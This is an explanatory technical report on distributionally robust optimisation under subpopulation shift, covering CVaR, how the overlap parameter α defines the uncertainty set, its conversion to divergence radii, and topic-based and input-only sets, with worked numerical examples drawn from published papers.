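# Distributionally robust optimisation under subpopulation shift: how the overlap parameter trades worst-case against average performance

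## What is a subpopulation shift, and why can a good average hide it?

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a family of methods for making a decision or training a model when the probabilities that will apply in use are uncertain. In machine learning, researchers often use it against subpopulation shift, where the people, images or documents a model is used on are only part of the population that supplied its training data, or mix the same groups in different proportions. A model with a high average score can do badly on such a part. DRO trains for the worst part, and the overlap parameter α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the size of the smallest part considered. At α = 1, the only part considered is the whole population, so training is ordinary. Smaller values protect smaller subpopulations but often reduce average performance.

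### Training data, test data and the shift between them

A learning algorithm uses examples, each usually an input paired with its correct answer. Statisticians treat these as random draws from a training distribution, $P$. The trained model is then used on examples from a test distribution, which may differ from $P$. A loss function $\ell(\theta; z)$ measures how badly a model with parameters $\theta$ does on an example $z$. The simplest is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate.

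Ordinary training picks the parameters with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples. Its technical name is empirical risk minimisation (ERM):

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; z_i)$$

This works well when the test distribution equals the training distribution and data are plentiful, because the average loss over the training examples is then a good estimate of the loss on the test distribution. If the two distributions differ, the average still estimates the loss on the training distribution, and collecting more data from that distribution will not correct the mismatch.

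In *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with realistic shifts, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) describe the training and test distributions as mixtures of domains, such as hospitals, regions or demographic groups. In a subpopulation shift, every domain in the test data also appears in the training data, and only the proportions change. In what they call domain generalisation, the test domains are new, such as a hospital that contributed no training patients or a wildlife camera in a new location. The distinction matters here because the methods discussed reweight the training distribution, and reweighting cannot produce data from a hospital that supplied none. In practice, the two kinds of shift can be hard to separate. A domain may be present in training but very rare, and one WILDS dataset, of satellite images, combines familiar regions with later years.

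Papers also define the term differently. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four basic types of subpopulation shift. In three of them, the training data are unbalanced because some classes are rare, some attributes are rare, or an attribute goes together with a class in training but not in testing (a spurious correlation). The fourth type covers attributes that are absent from the training data, which the definition used here excludes. This definition can also exclude changes within a group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) points out that DRO over known groups assumes each group's own distribution stays fixed. When that paper's experiments changed the make-up of the minority group, the worst-group accuracy of PDE, a competing method, fell by about 34.7%.

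In *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren, Sagawa and colleagues, 2019), the overlap is between distributions, so no individual example has to appear in both datasets. If a tenth of a training corpus consists of restaurant reviews and the model is later tested only on restaurant reviews, the overlap is 10%, even if every test review is new.

### How 95% can mean 50%

Take a population with two groups, one making up 90% of the data and the other 10%. The average accuracy is

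$$0.9 \times (\text{accuracy on the large group}) + 0.1 \times (\text{accuracy on the small group}).$$

If the small group makes up 10% of the data, a model with an average accuracy of 95% could score 95% on both groups, 99% on the large group and 59% on the small one, or 100% and 50%. On a task with two equally common answers, 50% is no better than guessing. With scores of 100% and 50%, the error rate would rise from 5% to 50% if the test data came from the small group alone. The average reveals less about smaller groups. If a group makes up 5% of the data, the model could get every member wrong and still average 95%.

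A shift can worsen the average even when the test data still contain both groups. With two groups, the change in average loss equals the change in the small group's share multiplied by the difference between the small group's loss and the large group's. If a model is 100% accurate on the large group and 50% accurate on the small one, raising the small group's share from 10% to 50% raises the error rate by 0.4 × 0.5, from 5% to 25%. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) gives the formula for any number of groups. The effect still depends on how far the proportions move, how unequal the group losses are, and whether the shift is towards harder groups, which worsens the average, or easier ones, which improves it.

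Gaps of this size occur in real models. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) used ERM to train neural networks on three datasets in which the label correlates with an irrelevant feature. In Waterbirds, which consists of composite photographs, water birds mostly appear against water and land birds against land. In CelebA, which consists of celebrity portraits, the task is to tell blond from dark hair, and few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" are a misleading clue to contradiction.

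| Dataset | Smallest group in the training data | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Water birds on land, 56 of 4,795 | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | Blond men, 1,387 of 162,770 | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | "Follows from" with a negation word, 1,521 of 206,175 | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Training accuracy did not reveal the problem, since the same models were right on at least 99.9% of the training examples in every group. A high average on test data can also hide poor accuracy on one group. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped ERM training early on Waterbirds, average accuracy fell only to 93.8%, but accuracy on the worst group fell to 6.7%.

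Part of the cause is that the ERM objective weights each group by its size. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) gives a simple example in which a single number $\theta$ must be chosen for everyone. The majority wants −1, the minority wants +1, and each person's loss is the distance from $\theta$ to the number they want. With a minority of 10%, the average loss for any $\theta$ between −1 and 1 is $0.9(\theta+1) + 0.1(1-\theta) = 1 + 0.8\theta$, which is lowest at $\theta = -1$. ERM therefore gives the majority exactly what it wants, for an average loss of 0.2, and leaves the minority with a loss of 2. Setting $\theta = 0$ would halve the minority's loss to 1 but raise the average to 1. The ERM solution would still be −1 if the majority were only 51%.

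### Three measures of performance

Average accuracy is accuracy over the whole test set. If the test set has an artificial mix of groups, researchers often weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training data, which gives the average for a test set with the same mix as the training data. Worst-group accuracy is the model's lowest accuracy on any named group, which need not be the smallest group. It is calculated only over the groups that researchers chose to list, so it can hide poor accuracy on a group that nobody thought of.

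The third measure is the worst-case loss over all subpopulations that make up at least a share α of the data, whether or not they are named in the list. It equals the average loss over the share α of examples with the highest losses. This is called the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a quantity from finance.

A second version of the two-group example shows how far the last two measures can diverge. Suppose a model is right on 96% of the large group and 86% of the small one. Its average accuracy is again 95%, and its worst-group error rate is 14%. But the worst subpopulation with a share of 10% can include every mistake in the data, from either group. Mistakes make up 5% of the data, so they fill half of that subpopulation and its error rate is 50%. The model that scored 100% and 50% has the same worst-case error rate at α = 0.1, although its worst-group error rate is 50%.

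Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) prove in *DORO* that if α equals the share of the smallest group, the worst-group loss cannot exceed the CVaR, because each named group is one of the subpopulations over which CVaR takes the worst case. A low CVaR therefore guarantees a low loss on every group of that size or larger, including groups that nobody has identified. The converse does not hold, since a high CVaR may mean only that the model makes some mistakes, as any imperfect model does.

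### The DRO objective

DRO starts from a set of test distributions that the model might plausibly face, the uncertainty set $\mathcal{Q}$. For each candidate model it finds the distribution in the set on which that model has the highest expected loss, and it then picks the model for which this highest loss is smallest:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q}\left[\ell(\theta; z)\right]$$

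The symbol "sup" stands for the largest value over the set, and $\mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q}$ for the average over examples drawn from $Q$. The formula is useful because it does not include the true test distribution. As long as that distribution lies in $\mathcal{Q}$, the model's expected test loss cannot be higher than the worst case that training minimised. This bound is not guaranteed if the distribution lies outside $\mathcal{Q}$, and a very large set can make the worst case so bad that the bound is useless.

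The objective depends on the choice of $\mathcal{Q}$. If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains only the training distribution, the objective is the same as in ERM. If it contains every distribution that makes up at least a share α of the training distribution, the inner maximum is the CVaR. If it contains every mixture of a fixed list of groups, the method is group DRO. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it cannot exceed the largest of them, and group DRO therefore minimises the loss on the worst group.

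### Training with and without group labels

Group DRO requires a group label for each training example. This is the group-aware setting, which Zhai and colleagues call "domain-aware". The group labels are not available to the model when it makes predictions. In the group-blind setting, the training algorithm has no group labels and may not even have the number of groups. CVaR works in this setting because it needs only the losses and a value for α.

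Group labels are often missing. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that operators of online services often do not ask for sensitive information, and that it may be unclear beforehand which groups deserve protection. Without labels, the uncertainty set must be larger, because the method has to guard against every sufficiently large collection of examples, including many that no real test population would resemble.

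Few experiments avoid group labels entirely. Researchers need them on the test data to report worst-group accuracy, and many methods that train without group labels still choose among models using a validation set (data held back from training) that has them. *ProME* (2026) follows this pattern. When Yang and colleagues compared 20 algorithms on 12 datasets, they therefore recorded separately whether group labels were available in training and in validation.

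### Origins

The idea is older than its use in machine learning. In their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) trace it to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. CVaR developed separately. In *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) looked for investment portfolios with a tolerable average loss across the worst outcomes, typically the worst 10%, 5% or 1%. They showed that this average can be minimised without first finding where the worst outcomes begin, and that with a finite set of sampled scenarios the problem often reduces to linear programming, which standard software can solve.

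Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues (2011), in *Robust Solutions of Optimization Problems Affected by Uncertain Probabilities*, built uncertainty sets that contain every probability distribution within a chosen statistical distance of the observed frequencies. They wanted to protect against sampling error, so each set was in effect a confidence region and shrank as data accumulated. Protecting against a real change in the population requires a set that stays the same size however much data there is. Duchi and Namkoong (2018) make this difference explicit in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*.

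Hashimoto and colleagues applied DRO to fairness without group labels. They proved that a DRO objective of this distance-based kind bounds the loss of every hidden group, provided one knows a lower limit on the smallest group's share. They also worried that users whom a system serves badly would leave, shrinking their group in the next round of training data and making the system serve it even worse. They simulated this with two groups that started with equal numbers and similar accuracy. On most runs, ERM lost its accuracy on one group after about 300 rounds, while DRO held at about 80%. They also tested text autocompletion on tweets in African-American and Standard American English, with ratings from paid online workers. In a simulation based on those ratings, DRO raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 on a five-point scale, with a slight loss for the majority. They nevertheless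 called the method unsuitable for decisions on loans or admissions, because the "minority" that DRO protects may not be the group with a history of discrimination.

Later work defined subpopulations in different ways. Duchi and Namkoong made the link to CVaR explicit, describing it as the expected loss of the worst subpopulation of size α. Oren and colleagues, working with mixtures of reviews and news, argued that targeting arbitrary subpopulations is too pessimistic and built theirs from topics. Sagawa and colleagues used labelled groups and large neural networks.

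## How does the overlap parameter define the set of test distributions?

### The set in three equivalent forms

Let $p_{\text{train}}(x)$ be the probability of an example $x$ under the training distribution $P$, and $p(x)$ its probability under a possible test distribution. (For continuous data, read "density" for "probability".) The uncertainty set for an overlap parameter α is

$$\mathcal{Q}_\alpha = \{\,p : \alpha\,p(x) \le p_{\text{train}}(x)\ \text{for every } x\,\}.$$

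A test distribution belongs to the set if, when scaled down so that its total probability is α instead of 1, it is no higher than the training distribution at any point. Oren and colleagues say that the training distribution then "α-covers" the test distribution. At α = 1 there is no scaling, and since both distributions total 1, the set contains only the training distribution.

The second form of the condition splits the training distribution into two parts:

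$$p_{\text{train}} = \alpha\,p + (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{other}}.$$

If $p_{\text{train}} \ge \alpha p$, subtracting $\alpha p$ from $p_{\text{train}}$ leaves a remainder that is nowhere negative and totals 1 − α. Dividing this remainder by 1 − α gives the distribution $p_{\text{other}}$ in the mixture. Conversely, the mixture implies the inequality because $p_{\text{other}}$ cannot be negative. A test distribution therefore "makes up" a share α of the training data exactly when it satisfies the inequality.

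Duchi and Namkoong allow the weight on $p$ to be any β between α and 1. This gives the same set as fixing the weight at α, because $\beta p \le p_{\text{train}}$ implies $\alpha p \le p_{\text{train}}$. The set for α therefore includes every larger subpopulation, and lowering α adds distributions without removing any.

The third form uses the density ratio, $L(x) = p(x)/p_{\text{train}}(x)$, the factor by which $x$ becomes more or less common at test time, and requires $L(x) \le 1/\alpha$ everywhere. With $n$ training examples of equal weight, no example can then have a weight above $1/(\alpha n)$. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020) write the set this way in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*. With 1,000 examples and α = 0.1, the highest possible weight is 0.01, so any distribution in the set gives positive weight to at least 100 examples.

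For a known shift, the true overlap α* is 1 divided by the largest density ratio. If a group's share rises from 10% of the training data to 100% of the test data, the largest ratio is 10 and α* is 0.1. If its share rises only to 50%, the ratio is 5 for that group and 5/9 for everyone else, so α* is 0.2.

### Finding the worst distribution

For a fixed model, the worst distribution in the set is the one that maximises the expected loss. It assigns probability to examples in descending order of loss, giving each as much as the cap allows, $p_{\text{train}}(x)/\alpha$, until the total reaches 1. The last example to receive any probability may get less than its cap.

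The distribution in the set with the highest expected loss gives the highest-loss examples as much probability as the cap allows. If it left one of them below the cap while giving probability to a lower-loss example, moving probability to the higher-loss example would raise the expected loss. Examples at the cap are 1/α times as common as in training, so they make up a share α of the training data. The worst-case loss is therefore the average loss over the share α of the training data with the highest losses, known as the conditional value at risk (CVaR).

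In an example corpus with three topics, topic A makes up 20% of the corpus and has an average loss of 40, topic B makes up 70% with a loss of 30, and topic C makes up 10% with a loss of 60. The topics are the units $x$, so the test distribution can change their proportions but not their contents. We find the worst case by filling the test distribution with the highest-loss topics first, in the order C, A, B.

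| α | Highest possible share of A, B, C | Worst-case share of A, B, C | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 35 |
| 0.5 | 0.4, 1, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 40 |
| 0.2 | 1, 1, 0.5 | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 60 |

At α = 0.5, for example, topic C can double to 0.2 and topic A to 0.4, which leaves 0.4 for topic B. The worst-case loss is then 0.2 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 + 0.4 × 30 = 40. Topic B drops out once α falls to 0.3, the combined original share of topics A and C. The worst-case loss is 30 + 5/α for α between 0.3 and 1, and 40 + 2/α for α between 0.1 and 0.3. Below 0.1 it stays at 60, since no mixture of topics can be worse than topic C alone. These figures are for one fixed model, and retraining at each α would change the losses.

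When the units are individual examples, the share α may not correspond to a whole number of them. If there are ten examples and α = 0.25, each example's weight is capped at 0.4, so the two highest losses get a weight of 0.4 each and the third gets the remaining 0.2. If α is 1/n or less, where n is the number of examples, the worst-case loss is the largest loss in the dataset.

When αn is a whole number, the worst case is always a subset of αn examples with equal weights. This is because the expected loss is linear in the weights, so its maximum lies at a corner of the set, and every corner is a subset of this kind. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (2026) uses these corners to recover CVaR from a different kind of uncertainty set. Partial reweightings, such as the shift from 10% to 50%, also belong to the set, but none has a higher expected loss than the worst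 subset.

A set can also impose a minimum weight for each example. In one set from *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025), every example keeps at least a fraction 1 − ε of its training probability, and only the remaining ε can shift to examples with high losses. The worst-case loss is then (1 − ε) times the average loss plus ε times the CVaR. For the three topics at α = 0.2, the average loss is 35 and the CVaR is 50, so ε = 0.5 gives a worst-case loss of 42.5.

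Both of these papers write 1 − α where this report writes α, so a CVaR "at level 0.9" in their notation is the average over the worst 10%.

### The dual form and the loss threshold

Sorting works for a fixed model, but during training the losses change at every step. A second formula for the same quantity, its dual form, replaces the search for the worst distribution with a search for a single number, η:

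$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \inf_{\eta}\left\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell-\eta)_+\big]\right\}.$$

Here "inf" means the lowest value over all η, and $(\ell-\eta)_+$ is the amount by which the loss exceeds η, or zero if it does not. The average is over only the training distribution.

The proof is short. For any $p$ in the set and any η,

$$\mathbb{E}_p[\ell] = \eta + \mathbb{E}_p[\ell-\eta] \;\le\; \eta + \mathbb{E}_p\big[(\ell-\eta)_+\big] \;\le\; \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell-\eta)_+\big].$$

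The first inequality replaces negative terms with zero, and the second uses the cap on the density ratio. Every choice of η therefore gives an upper bound on the loss under every distribution in the set. Let $p$ be the worst distribution and η the loss at which the filling stopped. Examples with losses below η have zero probability, so the first inequality is an equality. Examples with losses above η are all at the cap, so the second is also an equality and the bound is exact.

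The best η is thus a threshold that separates the worst share α of the losses from the rest, known in finance as the value at risk. This also follows from the formula. Raising η by a small amount adds that amount to the first term and subtracts that amount times (share of losses above η)/α from the second. The total falls as long as the share of losses above η exceeds α.

For the three topics at α = 0.2, a threshold of 30 gives 30 + (0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 30)/0.2 = 55. A threshold of 40 gives 40 + (0.1 × 20)/0.2 = 50, the correct value, and a threshold of 50 gives 55 again. The best threshold is not always unique. At α = 0.1, every threshold from 40 to 60 gives 60.

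One can minimise over the model's parameters and η together during training. Duchi and Namkoong point out that this joint problem is convex whenever the loss is convex in the parameters, so every local minimum is global. At a given η, examples with losses below η have no effect on the model's update, and those with losses above it count 1/α times as much as in ERM.

### Converting α into a divergence radius

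Many DRO papers do not cap the density ratio. They limit an average penalty on it, $\mathbb{E}_P[f(L)] \le \rho$, where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1) = 0$. The average is a divergence, a measure of how far the test distribution is from the training distribution, and the limit ρ is the radius of the set, which is often called a ball. A common choice is the Cressie-Read family of divergences, which has a parameter $k$:

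$$f_k(t) = \frac{t^k - kt + k - 1}{k(k-1)}.$$

At $k = 2$ this function is $\tfrac12(t-1)^2$, which gives the chi-squared divergence. As $k$ approaches 1, the divergence becomes the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Kuhn and colleagues list both as special cases of the family. Because the average of $L$ under the training distribution is 1, the condition simplifies to $\mathbb{E}_P[L^k] \le 1 + k(k-1)\rho$.

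How large must ρ be for the chi-squared ball to contain the whole α set? For any distribution in the set, $L$ lies between 0 and 1/α, so $L^2 \le L/\alpha$. It follows that

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[(L-1)^2\big] = \tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}_P[L^2]-1\big) \le \tfrac12\left(\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P[L]-1\right) = \tfrac12\left(\tfrac1\alpha-1\right).$$

A radius of ½(1/α − 1) is therefore enough. No smaller radius is enough if the training distribution has a part with a share of exactly α. When the test distribution consists of that part alone, $L$ is 1/α on it and 0 elsewhere, so the divergence equals ½(1/α − 1).

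Published conversions are often looser. Levy and colleagues use the same inequality but drop the factor of ½ in their proof, which doubles the radius. Zhai and colleagues use a radius of ½(1/α − 1)², and Hashimoto and colleagues get the same ball by using (1/α − 1)² with a divergence defined without the ½. Both proofs replace $(L-1)^2$ with its supposed maximum, (1/α − 1)², at every point, although only a share α of the data can have a ratio as high as 1/α.

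A subpopulation with share $s$ has a divergence of ½(1/s − 1), so a ball of radius ρ contains every subpopulation with a share of at least 1/(1 + 2ρ).

| α | Sufficient radius, ½(1/α − 1) | Radius ½(1/α − 1)² | Smallest subpopulation share that the radius ½(1/α − 1)² covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.125 | 0.031 | 94% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 8 | 5.9% |
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
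| 0.01 | 49.5 | 4,900.5 | 0.01% |

The two radii agree at α = 0.5. Below that, the squared version is larger by a factor of 1/α − 1, so a radius meant to protect groups of 10% would protect groups as small as 1.2%. Above 0.5, the squared version is too small. The proof fails there because $(L-1)^2$ equals 1 wherever $L$ is 0, which exceeds (1/α − 1)². This failure rarely matters in practice, since the smallest of two or more separate groups cannot exceed half the population.

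*Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026), which applies the cap to the proportions of groups, uses a similarly loose bound. It bounds the root-mean-square density ratio by 1/α, but the inequality $L^2 \le L/\alpha$ gives a tighter bound of 1/√α. At α = 0.1, these bounds are 10 and about 3.2.

Even the smallest chi-squared ball that contains the α set is larger than that set, because the ball limits the average of $L^2$ and has no separate cap on $L$. At α = 0.1, its radius is 4.5 and the limit on the average of $L^2$ is 10. If a group's share rises from 1% in the training data to 30% in the test distribution, the average of $L^2$ is about 9.5, so the test distribution is inside the ball. But its true overlap is only 1/30, so it is outside the α set.

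CVaR and the chi-squared ball also have different worst-case distributions. Under CVaR, every example with a loss above the threshold has a density ratio of 1/α, while examples exactly at the threshold can have a different ratio. Under the chi-squared ball, the ratio is proportional to the excess of the loss over the threshold, so the highest losses get the most weight. For the three topics at α = 0.2, CVaR splits the probability equally between topics A and C, for a loss of 50. The chi-squared ball of radius 2 puts one third on A and two thirds on C, for a loss of 53.3. With the squared formula, the radius is 8, which is large enough to put all the probability on C, for a loss of 60.

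CVaR is the limit of this family for large $k$, provided that the radius changes with $k$. The argument used for chi-squared works for every $k$ above 1 and gives a sufficient radius of

$$\rho_k = \frac{\alpha^{-(k-1)}-1}{k(k-1)}.$$

With this radius, the dual form that Duchi and Namkoong derive for the family becomes

$$\inf_\eta\left\{\eta + \left(\tfrac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell-\eta)_+^{k_*}\big]\right)^{1/k_*}\right\},\qquad k_* = \frac{k}{k-1}.$$

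At $k = 2$ the formula squares the excess losses. As $k$ grows, $k_*$ approaches 1 and the formula becomes the dual form of CVaR. Distributions in the ball satisfy $\mathbb{E}_P[L^k]^{1/k} \le \alpha^{-(k-1)/k}$. For large $k$ the left side approaches the largest value of $L$ and the right side approaches $1/\alpha$, so the constraint becomes the original cap, $L \le 1/\alpha$. If $\rho$ stayed fixed while $k$ grew, the ball would instead shrink to the training distribution alone.

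For a finite $k$, α and ρ therefore can't be converted exactly into each other. Duchi and Namkoong show that the worst-case loss over a divergence ball is a worst-case mixture of CVaRs at different values of α, and they call it "challenging" to connect such a ball precisely with one subpopulation size.

### Why CVaR bounds the worst-group loss

The mixture form of the set explains the bound on worst-group loss from the previous section. If a group $g$ makes up a share $\pi_g$ of the training data and has its own distribution $p_g$, then $\pi_g\,p_g \le p_{\text{train}}$, so $p_g$ is in the α set whenever $\pi_g$ is at least α. With α at the smallest group's share, this covers every group. A large enough chi-squared ball contains the α set in turn, which adds a second inequality:

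$$\max_g\ \mathbb{E}_{p_g}[\ell] \;\le\; \text{CVaR}_\alpha \;\le\; \text{worst-case loss over the chi-squared ball with } \rho \ge \tfrac12\left(\tfrac1\alpha-1\right).$$

Zhai and colleagues prove the second inequality too, with their larger radius. The first holds even if the groups overlap.

Setting α above a group's share π still gives that group some protection. If losses are never negative, the group's average loss is at most α/π times the CVaR, because the total loss of the worst share π cannot exceed that of the worst share α. For example, a group whose share is half of α could have an average loss of up to twice the CVaR.

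The bound can also be far above the true worst-group loss. Hashimoto and colleagues expect it to be tight when everyone in a group has the same loss, since the threshold η then separates whole groups. They say it is loosest when a group has a low average loss but a few of its members, making up about α of the whole population, have very high losses.

The three topics illustrate this if the units are now individual documents. Suppose every document in topic A has a loss of 40 and every document in topic C a loss of 60. Topic B still averages 30, but one in seven of its documents has a loss of 120 and the rest have a loss of 15. These high-loss documents make up exactly 10% of the corpus, so at α = 0.1 the CVaR is 120, twice the loss of the worst topic. The worst-case distribution consists entirely of documents from topic B, even though B has the lowest average loss.

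If losses are never negative and the groups cover the whole population, the CVaR is at most 1/α times the worst-group loss. This is because the average loss over the worst share α is at most the overall average divided by α, and the overall average is at most the worst-group loss. The zero-one loss can reach this bound. If every group has an error rate of 10% and α = 0.1, the worst-case subpopulation consists entirely of mistakes, so the CVaR is 100%. Building the set of test distributions from whole groups removes the gap between the worst-case loss and the worst-group loss, but someone then has to decide what the groups are.

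## Which subpopulations should the set contain?

Two uncertainty sets with the same α can contain very different distributions, because the designer chooses what the cap applies to. The cap can limit how much more common a single example, a topic, an input regardless of its label, or a labelled group becomes at test time.

Larger units give a smaller set, because the examples in a unit can only become more or less common together. This lowers the worst-case loss or leaves it unchanged, but the smaller set gives no guarantee for the populations it leaves out.

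### Arbitrary sets of examples

The example-based set requires the least prior knowledge, since α is the only parameter to choose. Its weakness is that CVaR treats all high-loss examples alike, whether they come from a group that the model fits poorly or are mislabelled, garbled or unpredictable.

Oren and colleagues illustrate the problem with a language model, which assigns a probability to every possible sentence. Its loss on a sentence is minus the logarithm of that probability (the log loss). Their example has only six sentences, two from reviews and four from news, and one of the six is ungrammatical and extremely rare. ERM matches the training frequencies, so it gives little probability to reviews, which make up 10% of the data. If α is low enough, the test distribution can consist entirely of the sentence the model rates least likely. Giving all six sentences a probability of 1/6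 then minimises the worst-case loss, but the model produces the ungrammatical sentence as often as any other.

Something similar happened with real text. At α = 0.2, the models that Oren and colleagues trained against arbitrary sets of sentences had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) above 80 on restaurant reviews. An ordinary model scored 43 even when reviews made up only 10% of its training corpus.

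The CVaR guarantee still holds in such cases, but the bound is so high that it provides little information about any real test population, and training concentrates on examples that no model could predict well.

### Mixtures of topics

Oren and colleagues therefore apply the cap to topics, as in the earlier example with topics A, B and C, and call the resulting objective topic CVaR. An ungrammatical sentence can become more common only if the rest of its topic does too, so it has little effect on the worst case.

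They found the topics automatically with latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. The method assigns each word to a topic, and each sentence goes to the topic with the highest total probability. They chose ten topics because this number gave stable clusters of similar sentences. The language model never receives the topic as an input.

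Topics alone do not solve the problem, because some are harder to predict than others. A topic's average log loss has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_z}[-\log p_\theta(x)] = H_z + \text{KL}(p_z\,\|\,p_\theta).$$

Here $p_z$ is the distribution of sentences in the topic and $p_\theta$ is the model. The entropy $H_z$ is the loss that even a perfect model of the topic would have. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the excess over that minimum and the only part that training can reduce. If news has higher entropy than reviews, it can remain the worst topic even when the model predicts news almost as well as possible.

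The effect can be large. Suppose that news and reviews have no sentences in common, that the model is perfect within each topic, and that α is small enough for the test data to consist of either topic alone. The model must still divide its total probability, giving a share $w$ to news and $1-w$ to reviews. In bits, its loss is $H_{\text{news}} - \log_2 w$ on news and $H_{\text{reviews}} - \log_2(1-w)$ on reviews. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, which requires

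$$\frac{w}{1-w} = 2^{\,H_{\text{news}}-H_{\text{reviews}}}.$$

If a news sentence has 3 bits more entropy than a review sentence, news gets 8/9 of the probability. If the difference is 10 bits, reviews get less than 0.1%. If reviews made up 10% of the corpus, ERM would have given them 10%, so a method meant to protect the rare topic harms it in this case. Oren and colleagues found that CVaR with the raw log loss pushed their models almost entirely towards difficult topics such as long news stories.

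Their remedy is the baselined loss, which subtracts the best achievable loss:

$$\ell(x,z;\theta) = \log p(x\mid z) - \log p_\theta(x).$$

Its average over a topic is the Kullback-Leibler term alone. In the two-topic example, the losses become $-\log_2 w$ and $-\log_2(1-w)$, which are equal when each topic gets half the probability.

Nobody knows the true entropy of a topic, so Oren and colleagues estimated it by fitting each topic with a bigram model, which predicts each word from the previous one. Overestimating every topic's entropy by the same amount does no harm, because it shifts every topic's baselined loss equally and doesn't change which topic is worst. But if the bigram model overestimates one topic's entropy by more than the others', that topic's baselined loss will be too small relative to the others, and the objective will give that topic too little weight.

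The choice of topics matters more than these estimates. In the review experiments, removing the baseline made the models less robust, but removing the topics reduced robustness far more. Topic CVaR protects a test population only if that population is close to a mixture of the chosen topics. For example, complaints about one restaurant chain might be a narrow part of a food topic. No mixture of whole topics would resemble them, so lowering α would not bring them into the set.

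### Shifts in the inputs only

In many tasks, each example pairs an input $X$ with a label $Y$, and it may be reasonable to assume that the inputs will change while the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. This is plausible when people label inputs by looking at them, as annotators do with photographs. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, build a set on this assumption. It contains every distribution of inputs that makes up at least a share α of the training inputs, with the distribution of labels given an input held fixed. They call this the marginal set. They call the ordinary example-based set the joint set because it lets inputs and labels shift together.

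A test distribution in the marginal set can make an input more common, but it cannot select only the cases in which that input received an unlucky label. What matters for each input is therefore its expected loss, averaged over possible labels:

$$R(x) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(\theta;(X,Y))\mid X=x].$$

This is the conditional risk, and the worst-case loss over the marginal set is its CVaR. The dual form is the same as before, except that $R(X)$ replaces the individual loss $\ell$. The joint version is never smaller, because for any input and any threshold η

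$$\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid X]-\eta\big)_+ \le \mathbb{E}\big[(\ell-\eta)_+\mid X\big].$$

On the left, losses below the threshold offset losses above it, whereas on the right they count as zero. The two versions are equal when the input determines the label.

Label noise can make the joint worst case much worse than the marginal one. In the earlier example with a 10% error rate in every group, the joint worst case at α = 0.1 had an error rate of 100%. If those errors come from label noise that affects every input equally, the marginal worst case has an error rate of 10%, because every input has the same chance of error.

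Duchi and colleagues also give a regression example with a minority of 15%. The minority's inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and each label is exactly $-X$. The majority's inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each label is $X$ plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The loss is the absolute error, and the model is a straight line through the origin, $\theta X$, which cannot follow both trends.

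Take the line $\theta = 1$, which follows the majority's trend. Its average loss is 1 on the minority and about 0.80 on the majority, where the whole loss is due to noise. The worst 15% of the population depends on the set:

| Set at α = 0.15 | Worst-case loss | Minority's share of the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | about 1.90 | about 25% |
| Marginal | about 1.16 | about 60% |

Three quarters of the joint worst case consists of majority examples with unusually large noise, which no line could predict. The marginal worst case consists mostly of minority examples, and its loss is much closer to the minority's true loss of 1.

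The marginal set is harder to use because the conditional risk can rarely be measured directly. It can be estimated when several people label the same input, as in a dataset Duchi and colleagues used, where 13 people rated the similarity of each pair of words. When each input occurs only once, they assume that similar inputs have similar expected losses. Their method then spreads each example's loss over its neighbours, with a penalty that grows with distance, before it looks for the worst share α. The user sets a constant for how quickly the conditional risk can change. If the constant is zero, the method averages the losses of all examples and becomes ERM. If it is infinite, the method does no averaging and becomes joint DRO. Setting the constant too low can therefore hide a minority with high expected losses, while setting it too high can let noise back into the worst case.

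### When labels also depend on something unmeasured

The other assumption, that the relation between inputs and labels stays fixed, fails if the subpopulations differ in something nobody recorded. Duchi and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a person will reoffend from the type of crime. Income, location and education also affect reoffending, and they may vary between racial groups. Two people with the same recorded input can then have different risks, and a shift towards one group changes the relation between inputs and labels.

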